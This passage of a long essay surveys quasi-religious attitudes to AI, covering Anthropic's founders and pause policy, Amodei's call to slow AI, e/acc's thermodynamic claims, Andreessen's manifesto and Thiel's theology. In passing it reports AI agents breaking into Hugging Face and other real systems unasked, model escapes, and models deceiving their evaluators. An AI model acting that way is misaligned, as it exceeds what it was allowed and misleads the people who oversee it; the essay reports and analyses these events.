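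Anthropic's personal ties to effective altruism are close too. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who works on Claude's character, and Dario Amodei were early signers of the movement's pledge to give away at least 10% of their income. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and joined Anthropic in 2025. The trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors has included Zach Robinson, who became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

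Even so, neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Émile Torres still considers Anthropic essentially an EA company. The denials are weak evidence against this, since people can hold a movement's beliefs without using its name. Any company also had reason to avoid the name after the fraud at FTX, and more reason after the Trump administration attacked EA.

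Anthropic's later history counts more strongly against Torres. Amazon and Google, which have no known interest in the movement's aims, invested billions of dollars, far more than the early donors. Some of the company's harshest critics write on the movement's forum. The 2023 argument is about a danger that might arrive within a decade, so it doesn't depend on the trillions of future lives in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Torres is probably right about where the founders' concern came from, but effective altruists disagree about whether anyone should work for such a company, so their doctrine doesn't explain the decision to build one.

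### Cures without prophets

Amodei is as hopeful about AI as he is afraid of it. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan about people living in harmony with nature under the care of computers. He writes that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be, and that he concentrates on the risks because they are the only obstacle to a fundamentally good future.

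The essay describes what could happen within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Millions of copies would form a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, prevent or cure most infectious disease, cancer and mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Poor countries' economies might grow by 20% a year. He expected many people who saw all this happen to be moved to tears.

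In the same essay he says he is put off by people who talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks it is dangerous for companies to see themselves as shaping the world alone, and dangerous to treat practical technical goals as religious ones.

The disclaimer is about how leaders talk and see themselves, and it doesn't change Amodei's forecast. A doubled lifespan within a decade is almost as sweeping as much of what Kurzweil expects. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei does limit what he predicts. He rejects the idea of a singularity that remakes everything in days, arguing that intelligence alone could not do this because experiments on living things take time, data may be missing, laws and institutions move slowly, and some problems are too chaotic to predict. He instead expects biology to progress about ten times faster than usual, which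 people can check by counting cures.

The essay is not religious by the content test, because it has no god or afterlife, and Amodei says repeatedly that the good outcome is not guaranteed. It comes closer to religion by the function test, because it gives the company's staff a mission on which millions of lives depend. Amodei also has a personal reason for haste that doesn't depend on distant generations. He recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. The young Yudkowsky similarly wanted superintelligence in time to save his grandparents.

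Amodei has made the same complaint about fear of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, dated 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he warns against "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He also wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on, but eight months later he called for a slowdown.

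### The promise to pause

Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. It made this a formal commitment that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what anyone else did.

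A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

Legg gave Yudkowsky the same reason in 2008, that a careful group which falls behind has no influence. This is consistent with Anthropic's founding argument, but it also shows how little that argument can restrain the company. If safety research requires a place at the frontier, almost any pause that makes Anthropic lose its place will seem to harm safety. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the new condition will rarely apply. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the condition holds, as OpenAI does with its promise to stop competing.

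### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

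In the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but raced because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He did not accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but he thought no private company should make that gamble on its own, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

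Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He therefore gave up money to speak. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he predicted that pressure would make companies cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, other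 colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that another former employee, Joe Benton, announced days later that he had left a safety team to hold AI companies to account.

Hubinger's admission is in tension with the 2023 rule that developers should assume the worst until they have evidence against it, though it does not prove that the problem cannot be solved. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the facts, but Hubinger stayed because he thinks the company's presence helps.

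### The call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for changing his advice: AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

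He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have learned too little from the weak models available. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This answers the Future of Life Institute only in part, because its letter called for using the time to write safety rules as well as to do research.

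The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* adds that the evaluators could publish their main findings without the company editing them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
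3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These could range from bans on plainly dangerous uses to a general slowdown, which Amodei thinks unlikely soon because countries could cheat.

Altman agreed with the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Musk qualified his, saying that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. None of them committed to the second or third step. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

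Events only partly explain Amodei's change of mind. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reported that by June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Its stated concern then was that AI was speeding up AI research, the process Good described in 1965. The company had long expected this, and its own staff could now watch it happen.

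### What Anthropic has done since

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, which had examined OpenAI's agents, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets.

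On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models. He said no security incident had caused the delay. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems during it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly followed break-ins or escapes, and Anthropic had paused some tests that summer after its models broke into real systems, but this delay seems to have been a precaution. It also goes further than the February policy required, unless Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead.

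The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. That is about a fifth of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks the danger calls for, and he describes it as an experiment and a first step. If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, while 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%.

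### Fear, advantage or regulation

The simplest reading is that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Amodei worked on AI risk in 2016, before he had a company to promote, and Hubinger's remark that there was no plan was strange to publish shortly before a share sale. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But they can be sincere and still put only modest effort into safety. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* cites Anthropic's own figure that about 6% of its research and development computing power had recently gone to safety. That figure excludes staff time, but it is small for a company that exists to do safety research.

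Others suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was in the lead when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. Unlike Musk in 2023, a leading company does not need time to catch up, but a joint slowdown still helps it keep its lead. Amodei himself lists as a benefit that companies could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Warnings about a product's immense power can also impress investors, and Quartz read his January essay partly as a "positioning statement".

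The six-week delay is the best evidence against the commercial reading, because Anthropic acted alone and its competitors could use the time. But Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. By then, it no longer put the share sale at risk. The February revision supports the commercial reading, since Anthropic dropped a promise when competition made it hard to keep.

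A wish for favourable regulation fits the details of Amodei's proposals least well. Companies that want convenient rules usually ask for one national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects them from lawsuits. Amodei asks for a federal law that lets states go further in most areas and leaves companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He does propose audits and evaluators that Anthropic already has and smaller rivals would have to pay for, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China. Those measures would help Anthropic, but someone who believed his warnings would also ask for them.

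## Guillaume Verdon and Marc Andreessen: acceleration as a duty

Guillaume Verdon and Marc Andreessen think people have a moral duty to build advanced AI fast, whereas Anthropic's founders justify building it as the least bad choice open to them. Verdon, a Canadian physicist, bases the duty on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers, bases it on the lives he expects AI to save. They want almost the same policy, but Verdon looks forward to minds that are no longer biological, while Andreessen mostly expects AI to be a very useful tool.

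### A movement that began as a joke account

Verdon earned a doctorate in quantum machine learning and then worked for Google and its parent, Alphabet. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a late 2023 interview, he describes a "crisis of faith" about his early ambition to capture the universe in a few equations. He later decided that thermodynamics was the physics that mattered most at human scale. He opened an anonymous Twitter account, Based Beff Jezos, to try out this idea on society and the economy. The account's name is a pun on that of Amazon's founder.

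The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the account's announcement of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to May 2022. The movement holds that technological progress, above all in AI, should go as fast as possible, and its name mocks effective altruism. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls that the founders met in Twitter's audio chats, where they discussed the meaning of life and bonded over making fun of effective altruists and AI safety. He thought pessimism about the future was spreading and wanted to spread optimism the same way. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023.

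The religious language is partly a joke. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he told people who claim to build a god in the human image that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". On the podcast, Verdon said that members sometimes do "cult-like things" but have no robes or ceremonies, and that part of the fun is that outsiders cannot tell whether they are serious. Even if they are, a law of physics hardly passes the content test for a god. The movement fits the function test better, because Verdon thinks people suffer from a "vacuum of spirituality and culture" and no longer feel they belong to any group, and he offers them a mission and people to pursue it with. He also encourages members to leave and start rival versions, which cults rarely do.

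### What England's inequality proves

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Bayeslord is another anonymous account. They rely on the physicist Jeremy England, claiming that his work shows which futures the universe favours.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asked a narrower question: how much heat must an organism release when it copies itself? Let I be a dish that contains one bacterium, and let II be the same dish one division later, with two. His inequality is

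*β*⟨Δ*Q*⟩ + Δ*S* + ln *π* ≥ 0.

- ⟨Δ*Q*⟩ is the average heat that the dish releases into its surroundings on the way from I to II.
- *β* is one divided by the temperature, measured in units of energy. Multiplying the heat by *β* gives the entropy that the surroundings gain. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to an observer.
- Δ*S* is the change in entropy inside the dish.
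- *π* is the probability that a dish which starts in state II will be back in state I after an equally long time, with one bacterium instead of two.

England derives this from the fact that the motions of particles can run backwards. For any two microscopic arrangements, the probability of going back, divided by the probability of going forward, is *e* to the power −*β*Δ*Q*. The more heat a step releases, the less likely it is to be reversed. England then gets the inequality by averaging over all the arrangements that a biologist would count as one bacterium or two.

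Because *π* is a probability, its logarithm is zero or negative. The first two terms, which together are the total entropy produced, must therefore add up to at least −ln *π*. A process with a one-in-a-million chance of reversing itself must produce at least 13.8 units of entropy. A bacterium's chance of turning back into food is far smaller. England estimated this chance from how slowly protein bonds break by themselves, and calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat.

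His other example compares RNA with DNA. The inequality implies that a small piece of RNA that copies itself every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and experiments suggest that the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so copying it at the same speed would require releasing at least 16, more than the reaction can supply.

For a population in which each copy reproduces at rate *g* and decays at rate *δ*, making a new copy produces at least ln(*g*/*δ*) units of entropy. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) notes that this minimum is positive whenever the population grows. It adds that some scientists see no need for England's "generalized second law", because the usual accounting for entropy already covers such systems. But *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's relation by a different route and finds that it rests on serious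 physical ideas. The problem is the conclusion e/acc draws from it.

According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy. But the exponential in England's derivation compares a process with its own reversal. It explains why one bacterium becomes two far more often than two become one, but it does not show that a universe with more bacteria, or more data centres, is more likely than one with fewer. The derivation also sets a minimum for the heat a replicator must release, which does not mean that releasing more is an advantage. A replicator that releases more heat can potentially grow faster, but it may simply waste the heat, and England was impressed by how little *E. coli* wastes.

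England's later theory of "dissipative adaptation", which Jezos and bayeslord cite by name, does address what shapes matter will take under a continuing supply of energy. But *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) acknowledges that using the general relation would require knowing the heat released in events too unlikely to measure. Nobody could do this calculation for a civilisation. England also wrote that, in physics, the atoms of a bacterium have no more agency than the atoms of the sugar it eats. A "self" that copies itself appears only once an observer decides what counts as a copy, so his equations are a poor guide to any purpose in the universe.

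### From "is" to "ought"

Jezos and bayeslord extend the e/acc argument from bacteria to capitalism. They say that evolution favours whatever replicates well, and that intelligence helps living things find resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that also compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever makes civilisation grow. Up to this point they are describing the world, rightly or wrongly. They then say that e/acc aims not just to acknowledge this principle but to "help its acceleration", and to follow the "will of the universe".

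The philosopher David Hume warned in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are cannot, by itself, establish how they ought to be. One reader made the same objection under the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her to die, and spends the appointment explaining how her body will feed the soil.

One of Verdon's answers to the objection, given on the Lex Fridman Podcast, compared thermodynamics with gravity, which people can disbelieve but cannot disobey. A critic quoted in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports a similar reply from the movement, that fighting the universe is pointless because people will lose. But if nobody can resist, there is nothing for a movement to do. Gravity also gives people no duty to fall, and engineers use their understanding of it to keep aeroplanes in the air.

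His second answer appeals to self-interest. He says systems that grow will outlast those that don't, so people can join the acceleration or "get left behind". This argument is at least valid in form, because it concerns what people should do if they want to survive, but it works only if humans are among the survivors. Fridman raised AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over people. Verdon replied that people decide which AIs to run, and will breed helpful ones much as they turned wolves into dogs. But dogs were never cleverer than their breeders, and when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, no customer had asked them to.

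In his best answer, Verdon stops trying to derive the duty from physics. He told Fridman that the process which produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going", and that people who cherish consciousness have a responsibility to spread it, because the only options are to grow or die. This closes Hume's gap with an ordinary moral judgement that many people share, but it leaves open what to do when growth conflicts with other things they value. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for restraint, named puppies, happiness and friendship when he debated Verdon. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, written by a listener, paraphrases Verdon as answering that evolution had made people like friendship. That explains where the value came from but is no reason to rank it below growth. According to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Verdon admitted at least once that growth and free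 energy were not the only things he valued for their own sake, and he cannot use physics to decide how much weight to give the others.

He prefers energy as a measure of progress because, unlike happiness or money, it is objective and hard to manipulate. The movement's goal is to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they command: as much as the sunlight reaching their planet, the whole output of their star, or that of their galaxy. But it is easy to increase energy use without making progress. A war, like a forest fire, would turn a great deal of free energy into heat.

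### Why e/acc trusts markets with safety

The case against regulation draws on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* summarises it as saying that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that rules slow adaptation by making companies and technologies more alike. They add that society is too chaotic for any central authority to steer.

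Variety helps a population adapt, but only because the population can survive most of the failures. Many start-ups can go bankrupt while other companies learn from their mistakes. If a start-up caused the extinction that Yudkowsky fears, no population would be left to adapt. Fisher's theorem is therefore a much better argument for experiments whose worst result is bankruptcy than for racing to superintelligence.

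Verdon rejects the charge that he is reckless. He thinks whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, that customers will avoid unreliable products, and that independent auditors will appear because buyers want them. He worries most about a cartel of large companies and the government, which he thinks safety rules would help create. He wants open-source AI to stay close behind the leaders. He also does not expect a sudden takeoff, because controlling matter requires slow and expensive experiments, a point Amodei makes too. If Verdon is right about all this, haste is less dangerous than Yudkowsky believes. But liability is a weak safeguard against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns.

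When asked how likely AI is to kill everyone, Verdon refused to give a number, saying the future is too chaotic to predict. Yet he also says that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". If the future is that unpredictable, his optimistic forecast should be ruled out too.

### Nick Land's machine, with and without people

A note to the 2022 text credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land, a British philosopher, in the 1990s described capital and technology as a single inhuman process that was taking control of its own growth. His 1994 essay "Meltdown" predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". *The no-human future* (2026) argues that both terrorists and technologists have used accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon, whereas Land had glimpsed something much darker.

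Verdon adopted Land's vocabulary along with the idea. He talks about the "techno-capital machine" and "hyperstitious" beliefs, which help to make themselves true. But he changed the mood from dread to enthusiasm. He thinks people who expect a better future will work to bring it about, so he has a practical reason to preach optimism whether or not the physics is right.

The early text's view of the fate of human beings is close to Land's. It says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Those who share Verdon's view call themselves post-humanists and expect consciousness to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. In another founding text, quoted by Mother Jones, Jezos and his co-authors promise to "usher in the next evolution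 of consciousness".

This puts Verdon near Sutton and the views Tegmark heard from Larry Page in 2015. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon, writing that he would not accept a murderous AI, because he would place less value on a world with less consciousness. That does limit what he would accept, but it protects consciousness in general rather than the people who are conscious now. Verdon told Fridman that augmented humans and purely artificial minds would probably coexist.

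Jezos and bayeslord answer the fear that the successors might feel nothing by arguing that evolution would weed out "zombie" intelligences, since conscious ones capture resources better. They give no evidence, and plants and bacteria have captured most of the resources on Earth without any obvious sign of consciousness.

Verdon's attitude to death also sets him apart from most people in this debate. He wants longer lives so that people have more time to learn, but he told Fridman, "I am for death". He argued that a system in which kings and companies never died would stop adapting, and he did not think he was so good that he should last forever. Verdon can hardly rely on Andreessen's main argument for speed, that delay kills people, because he thinks death serves a purpose.

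### Andreessen's creed

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, about ten weeks after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. He predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient tutor, every scientist and artist an assistant, and every leader an adviser. He also expects productivity and wages to rise, and says wars may kill fewer people because commanders will make better decisions. He calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation" to ourselves, our children and our future.

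He then answers the objections. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. Living things want to survive because they evolved to, he argues, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He asks what experiment could show the fear to be false. He names its promoters after the two groups who supported Prohibition in the United States: "Baptists", who sincerely want to save the world, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. He compares the "Baptists" to an apocalypse cult.

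The toaster comparison fails against Yudkowsky's argument, which does not require AI to come alive or to want to survive for its own sake. A chess program isn't alive, but it will defend its king because it cannot win otherwise, and a machine with almost any goal would similarly have a reason to avoid being switched off. Andreessen's demand for a test is fairer, since nobody can safely run an experiment on extinction. But researchers can test some of the steps in Yudkowsky's argument, such as whether models deceive their evaluators, and some models have done so.

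"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which followed in October 2023, argues less and reads much more like a religious document. Dozens of its sentences begin with "We believe", as in a church creed. It opens with what it calls lies that people have been told about technology, and later names "the enemy", a list of ideas that includes existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics. It calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". It ends with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" in place of footnotes and says that whoever reads them "will become a Techno-Optimist" too.

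The manifesto's saints include Based Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Adam Smith, Friedrich Nietzsche, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Land and the Ayn Rand character John Galt. They could not have agreed on a common creed. Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" but does not seem to have adopted his philosophy. He insists that the machine is not anti-human and "serves us", which is nearly the opposite of what Land predicted. The podcast Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism* traces the manifesto's influences from Land to Nietzsche and concludes that Andreessen fails to understand them.

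Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who defended Yudkowsky against Torres, objects to treating Andreessen as a believer in the singularity. Brennan thinks Andreessen expects AI to be something like the internet, an important technology that makes people richer but doesn't transform the cosmos. Andreessen's June 2023 essay supports this reading, since tutors and assistants are improvements to life as people know it. His manifesto fits it slightly less well, because he predicts an "intelligence takeoff" and a population that could grow to 50 billion and spread to other planets. But these predictions appear only in scattered lines, and he gives no date for a break in history and promises nobody eternal life. By the content test, he is the least religious of the major figures so far, though he uses the most churchlike form. He also showed little deference to actual religious authority when he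 mocked Pope Leo XIV online.

### Does delay kill?

The manifesto's most serious charge is that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because someone stopped the AI that could have saved them. The claim that slowing AI costs lives may well be true, and simple arithmetic shows how much is at stake if it is.

Suppose that a year's delay costs *L* lives because cures and safer machines arrive later, and that it lowers the probability of human extinction by *r*. With *N* people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

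*rN* > *L*, or *r* > *L*/*N*.

As an illustration, let *N* be 8 billion and *L* be 1 million, slightly fewer than the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. Andreessen lists car crashes among the causes of death that AI can fix. The delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If AI would instead end all death at once, *L* is about 60 million a year, and the delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

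The median AI researcher in the survey published in 2024 put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. Someone who accepts that figure should support a year's delay in the first case if it would remove at least 0.25% of that risk. In the second case, the delay would have to remove at least 15% of the risk, which is a large reduction for a one-year delay.

Andreessen's argument therefore requires AI to be very powerful, because otherwise delaying it would do little harm. But an AI that could end all death would have to understand biology far better than any human scientist and act on that understanding, which makes it much harder to dismiss as a toaster. If AI is more like the internet, it is less dangerous, but delaying it would also kill fewer people. Andreessen avoids this difficulty only by putting the risk at practically zero, so his charge of murder depends entirely on his answer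 to Yudkowsky.

The charge would also apply to people who build AI quickly. If causing deaths by delay is murder, then so is taking a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people, which amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Ordinary moral thinking treats neither as murder. People may die because a regulator holds back a new drug to test it, and others may reasonably call the delay too long. But the regulator doesn't intend anyone's death and doesn't yet know whether the drug is safe.

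Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence makes this argument more carefully by weighing the deaths from waiting against the risk of extinction. How long to wait depends on how quickly the benefit of waiting falls. If AI would end all death, another year's delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, roughly the share of people who die each year. If extra safety research would cut the risk by two points in the first year, one point in the second and half a point in the third, it is best to wait two years. This is why the best choice in Bostrom's model is often a delay, but seldom a long one.

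The threshold may be lower because doctors could keep using existing AI during a pause in training the most powerful models, so *L* may be much smaller than the total number of lives that AI could save. It also falls if future generations count equally, as in Bostrom's 2003 paper. A year's delay then has to cut the risk by only about a ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Verdon tells Fridman that people have a duty to press ahead for the sake of the "future humans" a larger civilisation could support. Unlike Bostrom, he does not weigh this against the chance that those people will never exist.

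If delay instead lets a less careful developer take the lead, *r* may be negative, in which case there is no reason to wait. This is a better argument for speed than the claim that delay is a form of murder, and Andreessen uses a version of it when he warns that China must not win.

### Buterin's alternative: speed up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 in an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agrees with Andreessen that technology has been overwhelmingly good and that delaying it usually does great harm. He makes an exception for superintelligent AI, because it could displace humans as the most capable beings on the planet. He also thinks the direction of progress matters as much as its speed. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also "decentralized" and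 "democratic".

Buterin argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, software that its makers can mathematically prove free of certain flaws, and tools that let people check what they read. Since this approach would speed up some cures and slow none, it avoids much of the harm Andreessen complains about. It also addresses Verdon's fear of a cartel, because Buterin wants the defences to work without a central authority.

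Some of Verdon's extremism is tactical. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he conceded that the best balance between central control and freedom always lies somewhere in the middle, and said he was pushing hard towards one side because the other had become too strong. He also welcomed d/acc as a "fork" of his own movement that looks for a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

Defensive technology would help most against people who misuse AI. It would help less against a machine that can find weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them, and some defensive tools, such as programs that find software flaws, also help attackers. Buterin seems to accept this. In January 2025 he suggested that, if making users and developers liable was not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. An enthusiast for technology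 can therefore come to support a pause, provided he does not start by assuming that the danger is imaginary.

### Investments and election money

Both men had money at stake. Verdon founded Extropic, which designs AI chips based on the physics of heat, and told Fridman that he wrote the e/acc manifesto around the same time. The company had raised $14.1 million by the end of 2023, and it will sell more chips if AI grows quickly. But Verdon had also left a secure job, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and spent about $100,000 on processors. He evidently acted out of conviction, though belief in his own product would explain most of these choices without a belief in the will of the universe.

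Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones, which also quotes his view that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". On that view his financial interest and his duty never conflict, so we can't tell from his conduct which one motivates him. His policy positions suit an investor in start-ups. He wants the large AI companies to build as fast as they can, but he doesn't want the government to protect them from smaller competitors, and he wants open-source AI left alone. He had praised technology in similar terms for years before the AI boom, which suggests that he is sincere, but he was already investing in technology then.

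The firm has also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group began with commitments of more than $100 million and reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its other backers included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group wants a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. Its first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action.

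Donors might want to defeat Bores because they believe that slowing AI amounts to murder, or merely because they want to avoid the cost of complying with fifty state laws. The second motive seems more likely for Brockman, because he signed OpenAI's November 2026 statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Someone who shared Andreessen's view of the risk would have had no need to say that.

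## Peter Thiel: AI regulation and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel draws on an actual creed, whereas Marc Andreessen only gave his manifesto the form of one. Thiel, an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, calls himself a "small-o orthodox Christian". He fears that the Antichrist, the tyrant who in Christian tradition deceives the world shortly before it ends, could take power by promising to protect people from technology. He thinks those who want to halt AI are preparing the way for the Antichrist. This belief easily meets the content test for religion, so "quasi-religious" is the wrong word for it. It is less clear how much of his case against restraint depends on the belief.

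### Girard, Schmitt and the Bible

Thiel's mentor at Stanford was the French thinker René Girard, whose theory of violence underlies much of how Thiel sees the world, according to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Girard thought that people learn what to want by copying one another, which makes them rivals for the same things. They copy hostility too, so violence can spread through a whole community. In his account, early societies stopped it by uniting against a scapegoat, whom they blamed for the disorder and killed. Girard believed the gospels undermined this practice by showing that the victim was innocent. He saw that as a moral advance, but one that also removed a restraint on rivalry. Late in life, he feared that modern states would escalate their conflicts until they destroyed everything.

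Girard also suggested that, because Christianity taught concern for victims, the Antichrist might win people over by claiming to care about them even more. The New World quotes Thiel telling an interviewer that the Antichrist will seem "Hyper-Christian, ultra-Christian" and only at the end prove deeply anti-Christian. Thiel often cites a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which such an Antichrist, a pacifist and best-selling author, offers the world peace.

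Thiel took from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, the idea of a power that holds back the Antichrist. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians predicts a "man of lawlessness" who will claim to be God, but says something restrains him for now. The letter does not identify this restraining force, called the *katechon* in Greek, and early Christians often took it to be the Roman Empire. Schmitt thought other powers had filled the role since. He feared that socialism would bring about "the satanic unification of the world", a phrase Arc Magazine takes from Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian whose work introduced Thiel to Schmitt.

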